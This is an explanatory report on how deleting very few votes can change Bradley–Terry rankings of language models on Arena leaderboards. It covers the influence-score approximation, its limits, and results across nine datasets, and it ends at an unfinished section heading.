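# How a few votes can change Bradley–Terry rankings of language models

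## How do votes become a ranking?

Public leaderboards rank language models from best to worst. Some use exam questions with known answers. For others, people read two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into one score per model. The best-known leaderboard based on votes belongs to Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting 0.003% of the votes in Chatbot Arena data was enough to change which model ranked first.

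### One vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, on any subject and in any language, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) says that a visitor with no clear favourite can continue the conversation with both models until one pulls ahead, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Arena's *FAQ* says that votes don't count towards the ranking if the voter already knows the names. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained a giveaway such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

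For each vote, the basic calculation uses only the names of the two models and the result, which is a win for one of them or a tie. It leaves out the prompt, the answers and the voter's knowledge of the subject, so it treats a specialist's vote on a proof the same way as a casual visitor's vote on a limerick. In checks by Chiang and colleagues, however, the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Arena also fits an extended version that adjusts for the style of the answers.

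Arena draws the two models for the visitor. Under its published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), most public models have the same chance of being drawn, but new and leading models can come up more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the list. To correct for the uneven draw, the fit gives more weight to votes on pairs that seldom come up. The scores then estimate what the results would be if every pair of models were compared equally often.

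### The platform and its users

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the site in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, with a list of nine models and 4,700 votes from about a week of voting. They belonged to LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2024 the site moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, still under the name Chatbot Arena (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In spring 2025 the team announced that it had founded a company, using the name LMArena, and the site officially relaunched under that name on 27 May 2025. The company shortened the name to Arena on 28 January 2026. Researchers still use "Chatbot Arena" for the datasets released under that name.

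Arena had collected 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 82 million by June 2026, when it also claimed over 10 million monthly users. Among its users, developers of language models have the most at stake. On a 2024 conference poster, Chiang and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the laboratories that had adopted the leaderboard. Huang and colleagues note that developers use such platforms to evaluate their models and design new ones. Developers can also enter an unreleased model under a codename, try several variants and receive the results privately before deciding what to release. According to its *How It Works* page, Arena shares some of the voters' feedback with developers. It also sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

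### The Bradley–Terry model

The simplest ranking would order models by the share of votes each one wins, but that share depends partly on a model's opponents. A new model that Arena pairs mostly with the leaders will win a smaller share than an equally good model that faces easier opponents, so a fair score has to account for the strength of the opponents.

The first leaderboard used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more influence than old ones. In a post on 7 December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS explained why it was switching to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the order of the votes makes no difference. Chess players improve and decline, but most language models don't change after release. LMSYS also had the full record of votes, so it didn't need to update ratings one game at a time.

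The method is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each model i a score θᵢ and makes the chance that i beats j depend on the two scores alone:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

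Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. With a score gap of 1, the higher-scoring model has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, it has an 88% chance. The odds of a win (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal exp(θᵢ − θⱼ), so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds.

The formula uses only the gap between two models' scores. Adding 5 to every model's score leaves every gap unchanged, and so every predicted chance as well. Votes therefore cannot favour one set of scores over the other, and statisticians say that the data identify only the differences. To publish definite scores, a platform has to choose a value for one model's score. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena set mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 at 1,114. A score of 1,300 is therefore meaningful only relative to other models' scores.

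The leaderboard scores also use a stretched scale taken from Elo, on which a 400-point gap corresponds to winning odds of 10 to 1. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, one unit of θ equals 400/2.303, or about 174 leaderboard points. This rescaling doesn't change any model's rank.

The ranking assumes that a model's strength stays fixed, but a company can change a model without changing its name. LMSYS therefore split some commercial models into dated versions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that voters should prefer the March version 57% of the time. LMSYS was unsure how to interpret the gap. Voters may really have preferred the March version, but the mix of users could also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never been compared with the models added after July.

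### How the fit chooses the scores

Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each recorded vote. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of all the votes, and Arena chooses the scores that maximize it. With many models, a computer has to search for these scores, but they satisfy a simple condition.

Suppose the computer raises one model's score very slightly. Every vote that the model won becomes more probable and every vote that it lost becomes less so. If p is the predicted chance of winning a particular vote, the logarithm of the probability rises at the rate 1 − p for a win and falls at the rate p for a loss. Summed over all the model's votes, the net rate is its number of wins minus the sum of the p's, and the sum of the p's is the number of wins that the formula leads one to expect. At the maximum this rate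 must be zero for every model at once:

actual wins of model i = sum of P(i beats opponent) over all votes on model i

The fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion. They cite an argument from the sports literature in its defence, that it makes little sense to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have won more games than it did. They reply that a finite set of results can mislead, so the fit may meet the criterion exactly and still miss the true strengths.

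If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B and loses 40, Bradley–Terry must give A a 0.6 chance of winning each vote for its expected wins to equal 60. A's odds are then 60/40, and the score gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405, which is about 70 leaderboard points when multiplied by 174. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so a model's total can end in a half.

The condition involves each model's total of wins and the list of opponents it met. Which of those opponents it beat does not matter. Take three votes in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and reverse all of them. Each model still has one win from the three, so every score stays exactly where it was. (Where Arena reweights the votes for uneven draws, the same balance holds for weighted totals.)

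### Votes between other models

A model's expected wins depend on its opponents' scores, and those scores depend on how the opponents did against everyone else. A vote between two models can therefore move a third model in the ranking.

An example with four models shows the size of the effect. A won 60 of 100 votes against C, B won 60 of 100 against D, and C and D split another 100 votes evenly. Voters never compared A and B directly. The fit puts C and D level, with A 70 points above C and B 70 points above D, so A and B are level too. If ten of the voters who preferred D to C switch to C, C wins 60 of the 100 votes between them and is then 70 points above D. A is still 70 points above C and B is still 70 points above D, so A is now 70 points above B, even though no votes involving A or B changed.

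Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats C at odds of 3 to 2 and C beats B at odds of 3 to 2, then A should beat B at 9 to 4, even if no one has ever compared them. This makes it practical to rank many models, because most pairs need few direct votes or none. But however the models are divided into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten one from the other. Otherwise some scores become infinite, as happens when a model has won every vote. An unbeaten record is unlikely on Arena, where each listed model has at least 1,000 votes.

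Real preferences may not obey the rule. Hamilton and colleagues quote a claim from 1983 that chaining results in this way is the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament, and they find it a little bold. Voters might prefer A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, perhaps because the models have different strengths. A single score per model cannot represent such a cycle. Zheng and colleagues compared predicted win rates with observed ones in the first week's data and judged the match relatively good, but this was a weak test, with only nine models and 4,700 votes. Chiang and colleagues make a more cautious claim that even if the formula is not exactly true, the fit still finds the Bradley–Terry scores that come closest to the real pattern of preferences, and one can still estimate their sampling error.

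On Arena, many models both meet directly and share opponents, and one fit combines the evidence from both. So when Huang and colleagues tested whether two particular models could trade places, they allowed votes between any two models on the list to be deleted.

### Rank and top-k set

A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models with a higher score. Two models with identical scores would share a rank, but Huang and colleagues saw no such case in their data. Arena lists models in this order, and since November 2025 it has shown a range of possible ranks beside each position to allow for sampling error.

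A rank doesn't show how far apart the models are. The distances are often small, as in the example that comes with *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind LMArena's leaderboards. The example fits votes that LMArena released in July 2025. The table lists its top seven models, each model's lead over the next, and the share of votes that the Bradley–Terry formula implies for that lead.

| Rank | Model | Score | Lead over next model, in points | Expected share of wins against next model |
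|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gemini-2.5-pro | 1124.07 | 26.19 | 53.8% |
| 2 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1097.88 | 4.54 | 50.7% |
| 3 | grok-4-0709 | 1093.34 | 13.95 | 52.0% |
| 4 | o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.39 | 1.25 | 50.2% |
| 5 | chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078.14 | 3.34 | 50.5% |
| 6 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1074.80 | 0.32 | 50.05% |
| 7 | deepseek-r1-0528 | 1074.48 | 3.20 | 50.5% |

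The sixth and seventh models are a third of a point apart, so the formula predicts that the higher-ranked one will win about 5,005 of 10,000 votes between them.

Many readers care less about exact positions than about which models are near the top. The top-k set is the set of the k models with the highest scores, regardless of their order; for k = 1 it contains only the leader. It changes when a model inside it falls below a model outside it. In the table, the sixth and seventh models could trade places without changing the top-5 set. To enter that set, the sixth model would have to close a 3.34-point gap with the fifth.

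## How can one find the votes that decide the order?

Deleting a few votes at random rarely changes the order of a leaderboard. Worst-case removal deletes the votes, up to a stated number, whose absence changes the result most. Finding those votes exactly would require trying every possible deletion, which would take far too long. Huang and colleagues therefore used an approximation that statisticians had developed to check studies in economics.

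A few votes can decide the order even when every vote is honest, whereas vote rigging involves an attacker adding false votes. In the abstract of a 2026 keynote talk, Huang and colleagues explained why this matters. People use a ranking to predict which model will do best on future tasks, but the prompts behind the votes are not a perfect random sample of those tasks. Researchers often accept such a mismatch because they assume that a slightly different sample would have led to the same conclusion. That assumption is doubtful if a handful of votes decides which model comes first.

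### A definition with weights

Give each of the N votes a weight wₙ, equal to 1 if the vote stays and 0 if it goes. The fit then maximizes a weighted log-likelihood:

θ̂(w) = the scores that maximize Σ wₙ × log(probability of the result of vote n)

Setting every weight to 1 gives the original scores. For a chosen fraction α, a deletion is allowed if it sets at most αN of the weights to 0. With 57,477 votes and α = 0.01, that means up to 574 votes. Huang and colleagues call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if no allowed deletion changes its top-k set.

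For two models i and j, with i ahead, the worst-case removal is the allowed w that makes the following difference as large as possible:

[θ̂ᵢ(all votes) − θ̂ⱼ(all votes)] − [θ̂ᵢ(w) − θ̂ⱼ(w)]

The first bracket is the original score gap and the second is the gap after the deletion. If their difference is larger than the original gap, j has overtaken i.

The level α = 0.01 is a convention from earlier work on this kind of check. A user who finds 1% too lenient or too strict can choose another value.

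### Too many deletions to try

According to MIT News' *Study*, there are more than 10^194 ways to delete 57 of 57,000 votes, or 0.1%. Testing each one would require fitting the Bradley–Terry model again. Even deleting just two of 57,477 votes leaves about 1.65 billion pairs to test, which would take 52 years at one second per fit.

The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't use the prompts or answers, so any two votes in which model A beat model B are interchangeable. With 50 models there are 1,225 pairs and three possible results for each, which makes at most 3,675 kinds of vote. Testing every deletion of one vote therefore takes at most 3,675 fits, and testing every deletion of two votes takes about 6.8 million. That is feasible with enough computers, but the number of combinations grows too fast for this shortcut to help with deletions of 57 votes, let alone 574.

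### The approximation from economics

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) proposed a way to avoid the search. They first circulated it in 2020, for economists who wanted to know whether a study's conclusion depended on a few observations. They let an observation's weight take any value, such as 0.99, instead of only 1 (kept) or 0 (dropped). Calculus then gives the rate at which the result changes as one observation's weight changes, which is called that observation's influence score.

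Deleting an observation lowers its weight from 1 to 0. If the result changed at a constant rate as the weight fell, the total change would equal the influence score, and deleting a group would change the result by the sum of the group's scores. Assuming a constant rate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent. It makes the group whose deletion changes the result most easy to find, because the largest sum of 50 scores comes from the 50 largest scores. The analyst fits the model once, computes N scores and sorts them. Broderick and colleagues call the resulting estimate of the largest possible change the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP, and this report also uses that name for the method.

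One of Broderick and colleagues' examples is a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on household profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score of 4.95, so deleting it should have moved the estimate to about +0.40. When they deleted it and reran the regression, the new estimate was 0.4.

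This change of sign means little by itself, because the original estimate was well within sampling error of zero. Broderick and colleagues got stronger evidence of sensitivity by deleting 15 households, which changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain in profit of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. They also tested a study of public health insurance in Oregon that had found clear benefits, most of them with p-values well below 0.01. For most of the health outcomes, deleting around 0.5% of the data reversed the sign.

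### How far one vote moves a score gap

Applying AMIP to a leaderboard requires the influence score of a vote. This score follows from the condition that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins.

Some notation is necessary. For vote n:

- yₙ is the result for the first-named model: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie.
- pₙ is the chance of a win that the fitted scores give to the first-named model.
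- xₙ is a column of numbers, one for each model, with 1 for the first-named model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. One reference model has a fixed score of 0, and its entry drops out.

The condition on wins then becomes

Σ wₙ (yₙ − pₙ) xₙ = 0

Suppose that the weight of vote n rises by a small amount δ. The sum on the left grows by δ(yₙ − pₙ)xₙ, so the scores have to move to bring it back to zero. Call their movement dθ. When the score gap in some vote m widens, the predicted chance pₘ rises at the rate pₘ(1 − pₘ). Over all the votes, the movement of the scores therefore lowers the sum by XᵀVX dθ. Here X is the table whose rows are the x's of all the votes, Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and V is a square table with the values pₘ(1 − pₘ) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two changes must cancel, so

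dθ/dwₙ = (XᵀVX)⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ)

This column holds the influence of vote n on every model's score. Entry i minus entry j is the vote's influence on the gap between the scores of models i and j. Deleting the vote reduces the gap by about that much.

The last factor, yₙ − pₙ, measures how surprising the result was. If a model with a 90% chance of winning does win, the factor is 0.1, and if it loses, the factor is −0.9. An upset therefore has nine times as large an effect on the scores as the expected result would have. The matrix (XᵀVX)⁻¹ accounts for the other votes, because its entries shrink as more votes bear on the same comparison.

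Huang and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of pₙ(1 − pₙ). Differentiating the likelihood does not produce that factor, and the general formula in Broderick and colleagues gives the version above. A program that used the printed version would underestimate the effect of upsets between unequal models, since pₙ(1 − pₙ) is 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance of winning and 0.25 when the sides are even. It might therefore miss the most influential votes, but it could not report a false change of order, because the method ends by refitting the model.

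### A small example

This example has four models and 300 votes. A won 60 of 100 votes against C, C won 60 of 100 against D, and B won 60 of 100 against D. Nobody compared A with B. The fit puts A ahead of B by 0.405, or 70 leaderboard points. The table gives the influence of each kind of vote on that lead.

| Result | Number of votes | Influence of one vote on A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| A beat C | 60 | +0.0167 |
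| C beat A | 40 | −0.0250 |
| C beat D | 60 | +0.0167 |
| D beat C | 40 | −0.0250 |
| D beat B | 40 | +0.0250 |
| B beat D | 60 | −0.0167 |

To put B ahead, one should delete votes with large positive scores. The best candidates are the 40 upsets in which D beat B, even though A took no part in them. Each adds 0.025 to A's lead of 0.405, so adding up scores gives an estimate of 17 deletions (0.405/0.025 = 16.2, rounded up).

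In fact, deleting 14 votes is enough. B then has 60 wins and 26 losses against D, which puts B 0.836 above D, while A is still 0.811 above D. The sum of scores underestimates the effect of the deletions because a vote's influence grows as similar votes are deleted. The first deletion moves the gap by 0.0253 and the fourteenth by 0.0377, while AMIP counts 0.025 for each.

So an analyst with a limit of 14 deletions would choose the right votes but wrongly predict from the sum that A stays ahead. The analyst would see that B had overtaken A only after refitting the Bradley–Terry model without those votes.

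### From pairs to the top-k set

AMIP can test whether two models trade places, because their order depends only on the sign of the gap between their scores. Huang and colleagues reduce the question about the top-k set to such comparisons between pairs of models.

The set of top k models can change only if a model inside it falls to or below the score of a model outside it, so it is enough to check every pair of one model inside and one outside. With M models on the list, there are k(M − k) such pairs, or 225 for the top five of 50 models.

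The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and note the top-k set.
2. List every pair with one model inside the set and one outside, and sort the pairs by score gap, smallest first.
3. For the first pair on the list, compute the influence of every vote on the gap.
4. Select the αN votes (rounded down) that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
5. Delete them and fit the model again. If the two models have changed places, stop and report the pair and the deleted votes.
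6. Otherwise go on to the next pair. If no pair is left, report that the search found no change.

The procedure checks the pairs with the smallest gaps first because they are the most likely to change places. This saves time because the procedure can stop as soon as one pair does. If no pair changes places, the procedure goes through the whole list, so the order of the checks doesn't affect the final answer.

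One can find a small set of votes by deleting them in order of influence until the predicted gap changes sign. Broderick and colleagues describe this version for studies in general. A count such as "2 of 57,477" therefore means that deleting those two votes is enough to change the order. The smallest possible number could be lower, which in this case would mean a single vote.

The votes in such a set need not be unique either, since each could be swapped for any other vote with the same two models and the same result. This matters when interpreting the prompts and answers behind the deleted votes.

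### Speed, and a more exact score

Huang and colleagues checked the top-1 and top-5 sets of a dataset with around 50,000 votes in under three minutes, on a personal computer with an Apple M1 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory. For one pair, they put the cost at the time of the original fit plus a number of operations that grows as

N log(αN) + NP² + P³

where P is the number of scores to estimate. The first term is for sorting the votes, the second mostly for building the matrix XᵀVX, and the third for inverting it. Leaderboards have many votes and comparatively few models, so all three terms stay manageable. The matrix is also the same for every pair, so a program can invert it once and reuse the result.

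Their software offers a second way to score votes, the one-step Newton approximation. Newton's method is a standard way to maximize a function, in which each step uses both the slope and the curvature at the current point. Here the program starts from the original scores, removes one vote and takes a single step towards the new maximum. The result is the influence score divided by 1 − hₙ, where

hₙ = pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xₙ

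Statisticians call hₙ the leverage of the observation. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high when few other votes provide information about the same comparison. In the example with four models, every vote has a leverage of 0.01. For a vote in which D beat B, the correction raises the score from 0.0250 to 0.02525, which is closer to the exact effect of deleting the vote, 0.02532.

On a large leaderboard the correction is usually tiny. The leverages of all votes add up to the number of free scores, so with 50 models and 57,000 votes they average less than 0.001. The correction matters more for a model with only a few votes. It doesn't remove the error from deleting many votes together, because the program still adds up the estimated effects of single votes. For 14 deletions in the example, the corrected sum is 0.354, but the true change is 0.431.

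### What a successful search proves

When the search succeeds, the result no longer depends on the approximation, because the analyst deletes the votes it found, fits the model again and sees a different order. Anyone with the data can repeat this. Tamara Broderick, a co-author of both the economics method and the leaderboard study, told MIT News that this is why users need not trust the theory.

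The worst deletion changes the result at least as much as any other deletion does. The change found by refitting the model without the chosen votes is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, even if the analyst found those votes by guessing.

Huang and colleagues also compared AMIP's predictions with the new fits. In all nine datasets they tested, two of them from sports, removing the votes AMIP had identified changed the leader, as predicted. But they tested only sets of votes that AMIP had found, so the test could not show whether it had missed others.

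An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. It shows that one set of votes per pair, selected by adding up influence scores, failed to change the order, but another set of the same size might succeed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, and their procedure correctly reports only that it found no change. Elsewhere in the paper, they call one dataset, MT-bench, "robust" at the 1% level, which is a stronger claim than the search can support.

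Theory gives only a limited guarantee that the approximation is accurate. Broderick and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, its error is at most C₁α when the deleted fraction α is small enough, while their bound on the change itself is C₂√α. As α falls, the error bound shrinks faster than the bound on the change, which helps explain why AMIP tends to work well for small deletions. But they don't expect the constants C₁ and C₂ to be useful in practice, and they warn that the theorem may require α to be below 1/N, which would mean deleting less than one observation.

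### Groups that hide each other

The most serious cause of missed sets is masking, in which several observations together have a large effect but none seems important alone. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) studied masking in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

In one of their examples, 1,000 points scatter around a line with a slope of −1. Ten more points, far to the right and high up, change the slope of the fitted line to +0.52. Deleting those ten points, 1% of the data, brings the slope to −0.99. AMIP doesn't find this set, because deleting one distant point barely moves the line while the other nine remain, so no point's score reflects the group's combined effect. AMIP selects some of the distant points and some ordinary ones, and deleting them leaves the slope positive. Scoring each point by the exact effect of deleting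 it alone doesn't help, because that effect is small too.

AMIP can miss even a single influential point. Huang, Burt and colleagues placed one point a million units in each direction from 1,000 ordinary points. This changed the slope of the fitted line from about −1 to nearly +1, and the line passed so close to the distant point that there was almost no error there. An influence score in linear regression is proportional to this error, so the point that determined the slope had a score close to zero. In this case, calculating the exact effect of deleting each point does identify it.

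In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways in which the effect of deleting a group of observations can differ from the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. In amplification, the group's effect is larger than the sum. They prove that in linear regression, deleting c identical observations with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one, which is always more than c times. In cancellation, one deletion partly undoes another, so deleting two observations can have a smaller effect than deleting only one of them.

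Leaderboards contain many identical observations, because all votes with the same models and the same result are the same data point. Deleting several identical votes can have a larger effect than the first deletion multiplied by their number, which is called amplification. In the four-model example, 14 deletions had 17 times the effect of the first. This made the prediction inaccurate but did not harm the selection, and refitting the model corrected the prediction. Amplification causes a miss when AMIP selects other votes instead because their individual effects appear larger.

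It is hard to tell from the regression examples how often masking happens on leaderboards. A point in a regression can lie a million units from the rest, while a vote records only two models and a result. A few votes can therefore dominate a comparison only when there is little other evidence about it, as with a new model or two groups of models that voters have seldom compared. So masking is probably milder on a leaderboard where each model has thousands of votes against many opponents, though it may still occur.

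### Deleting one vote at a time

A natural remedy is to delete the single most influential observation, fit the model again, recompute all the scores and repeat. In the example with ten distant points, each deletion weakens the group and raises the scores of the remaining members. Huang, Burt and colleagues found that this greedy procedure identified exactly the ten points. When they used exact single-deletion effects instead of influence scores, it passed all their tests, on both artificial and real data.

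Hu and colleagues obtained similar results for models other than straight-line fits. They compared stepwise selection with one-pass selection in several tasks, including logistic regression, the family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. Stepwise selection found a more influential set at every size they tried. They measured the effect on a prediction for a new case, not on the gap between two scores, so the advantage may be larger or smaller for rankings.

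The stepwise version can also fail. If the single most influential observation is not part of the most influential group, the procedure starts by deleting the wrong observation and cannot restore it. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist. Huang, Burt and colleagues could make the exact version fail only on data constructed for that purpose.

A search that refits the Bradley–Terry model after each deletion is slower. On a leaderboard with 57,477 votes, deleting up to 1% of them would require up to 574 fits for one pair of models, while AMIP needs one. Huang and colleagues left this slower search for future work. They mainly claimed that small sets of decisive votes exist, and a faster search was enough to show that. Someone arguing that a ranking is stable would have more reason to use the slower one.

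### Certificates of robustness

Even a thorough search can miss a set of observations whose deletion would change the conclusion, so finding none does not prove that none exists. A proof must cover every allowed deletion, including those nobody tried. One such proof could be a lower bound on the number of observations that one must delete to change the conclusion. If the bound is 200, for instance, deleting any 199 observations would leave the conclusion unchanged.

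Algorithms of this kind exist for linear regression, where the conclusion is the sign of one coefficient, such as whether a treatment raised or lowered profits. Huang, Burt and colleagues list Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), Freund and Hopkins (2023), and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025). According to Hu and colleagues, the guarantees in the two 2023 papers hold only in narrow settings, such as regressions with very few variables.

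Ordering two models on a leaderboard is a similar problem, since their order is the sign of the gap between their scores. But linear regression minimizes squared errors and has an explicit formula for its solution, which the Bradley–Terry fit generally lacks. A guarantee for linear regression therefore does not automatically apply to Bradley–Terry rankings, and Huang and colleagues provide none for these rankings. For one or two deleted votes, one could obtain a guarantee by trying every kind of vote. For hundreds of votes, their method can prove that a ranking is fragile but not that it is robust.

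## Which leaderboards change, and after how many removals?

In the nine datasets that Huang and colleagues tested (ICLR 2026), the number of deletions that changed first place ranged from 2 of 57,477 votes to 92 of 3,355. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi searched seven of the same datasets again in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026).

### The nine datasets

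Visitors to Arena's website cast the votes in four of the datasets. In Chatbot Arena they could enter any prompt. In Vision Arena they asked questions about images, and in Webdev Arena they requested web pages and interactive applications. In Search Arena they questioned models that can search the web, often about current events. A fifth dataset, also from Chatbot Arena, contains verdicts from language models instead of visitors.

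MT-bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, each with follow-up turns, that test skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. One MT-bench dataset has 3,355 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and the other has 2,400 verdicts from a language model. The last two datasets come from basketball and men's tennis, where the result of each game counts as a vote.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes | Deletions that changed first place (Huang and colleagues) | Share of votes | Deletions in the second search (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
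|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 |
| NBA basketball | game results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 |
| Chatbot Arena | language models | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 |
| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 50 |
| Webdev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | not tested |
| MT-bench | language models | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | not tested |
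| ATP tennis | match results | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 6 |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

(Huang and colleagues also give the size of the Search Arena dataset as 24,069. The share rounds to 0.25% with either number.)

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues call a finding questionable if deleting less than 1% of the data can change it. By that convention, six of the nine first places are questionable. The exceptions are the two MT-bench datasets and tennis, but tennis looks more robust than it is because its dataset is small. A single match is 0.36% of the data, and removing six matches is enough to change the top player.

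### Where the two searches disagree

The two teams report the same count for three datasets. For the other four, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed more deletions. If both teams fitted the same model to the same votes, these larger counts don't refute the smaller ones, because a set of deletions that changes the ranking does so whether or not another search finds it.

The Waterloo study's Vision Arena data had 29,849 votes, four more than the first study's, and the two teams may have treated ties differently. Ties can't fully explain why the studies' counts differ, because the NBA counts differ too and basketball games don't end in ties.

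The disagreement hardly matters for Chatbot Arena, since 5 votes of 57,477 is still less than 0.01%. It matters more for Webdev Arena, where Huang and colleagues found that 18 removals were enough and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found 179, because the two counts fall on opposite sides of the 1% line. The count of 179 looks too high when compared with the number of votes that must be reversed, so that the loser becomes the winner, to change first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted these reversals too, and in the other six datasets, deletion took between 1.5 and 2 times as many votes as reversal. On Webdev Arena, 12 reversals were enough, which would suggest 18 to 24 deletions, a range that includes Huang and colleagues' count.

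### Places below the first

Huang and colleagues also searched for deletions that change the top-k set on Chatbot Arena. The table gives the number of deleted votes for each k.

| Judge | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 29 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Language models | 9 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

With human votes, deleting a single vote changed the top 10. In that vote, tenth-place Gemini Pro had beaten eleventh-place Mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, and without it the two models traded places. Deleting a single vote, in which the 21st-place model had lost to Vicuna-13b, also changed the top 20. For the top 5, the search deleted three votes in which Qwen1.5-72b-chat had beaten GPT-4-1106-preview, and Qwen fell from fifth place to sixth.

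Changing the top 3 took 29 deletions, all of them losses by one model that then moved into the top 3. According to the paper's appendix, this was Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2, in sixth place. Two lines later, the appendix lists Mistral Medium in sixth place, so at least one of the names or ranks is wrong.

Huang and colleagues found that all the deleted votes were clear wins or losses, and each involved at least one of the two models that traded places. Votes between other models can also change the order in principle, as in the four-model example with no direct votes between A and B. On Chatbot Arena, the votes on the two models themselves evidently had more effect.

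These changes are local and barely alter the overall ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They deleted 30 Chatbot Arena votes, chosen to disturb the whole ranking as much as possible, and τ fell from 1 to about 0.994. The list has 64 models and therefore 2,016 pairs, so about six pairs changed order. Losing 30 votes is unlikely to change how a model near the top compares with one near the bottom.

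### People and models as judges

For Chatbot Arena, the model-judged rankings were more stable than the human-judged ones at the top 1, 5, 10 and 20, but less stable at the top 3, measured by the share of votes that had to be removed to change them. At the top 10, one removal was enough in both datasets, and the human share is lower only because that dataset has more votes.

On MT-bench, by contrast, the model-judged rankings were more sensitive than the human-judged ones for every set that Huang and colleagues tested (the top 1, 3 and 5). They suggest that this may be because MT-bench's human annotators were experts. They conclude that neither kind of judge gives systematically more sensitive rankings, and two sources of data with such small counts can't support a stronger claim. But replacing people with models doesn't solve the problem, since dropping nine of nearly 50,000 model verdicts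 was enough to change first place.

### The two decisive votes

Both votes behind the Chatbot Arena result concerned programming. One visitor asked how to write Python classes that others can install with pip, Python's installation tool. Huang and colleagues print both answers. GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, explained the whole process from creating the folders to publishing the package, with code for each step. The visitor voted for Vicuna-13b, a smaller open-source model that gave a short outline and broke off mid-word.

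The other visitor, a computer science student, wanted challenging C++ projects to list on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested projects including a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine. The student preferred the list from StripedHyena-Nous-7b, another small open-source model, which proposed chatbots, image recognition and shopping recommendations. These have no particular connection with C++.

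To judge how unusual these votes were, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, a much newer OpenAI model, to describe the differences between the answers in each pair and to rate the pair from 1 (very similar) to 5 (one answer clearly better). GPT-5.1 rated the first pair 4.5 and the second 5, and favoured GPT-4's answer both times. They conclude that one might regard the two votes as outliers, in which a visitor chose differently from most people.

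Broderick told MIT News that many of the influential votes may have been mistakes. She said the voters might have clicked the wrong button, paid too little attention, or not known which answer was better.

The GPT-5.1 check is weak evidence of careless voting on the platform. It covers two votes, with no sample of ordinary votes for comparison, and GPT-4's answer came first in both prompts. More importantly, influence scores are largest for upsets, so the search tends to pick out votes that most people would disagree with, even if such votes are rare.

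Surprising votes aren't necessarily errors. If a weak model has a 10% chance of beating a strong one under Bradley–Terry, we should expect about ten such wins in every hundred votes between them. Deleting two of one model's surprising losses while keeping those of its rivals doesn't correct the data or make the new ranking more trustworthy than the old one.

These two visitors had no special power over the result. Deleting any other win of Vicuna-13b over GPT-4-0125-preview would have had the same effect as deleting the first vote, and some of those other voters may have had good reasons for their choice.

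### Which version of GPT-4 led at first?

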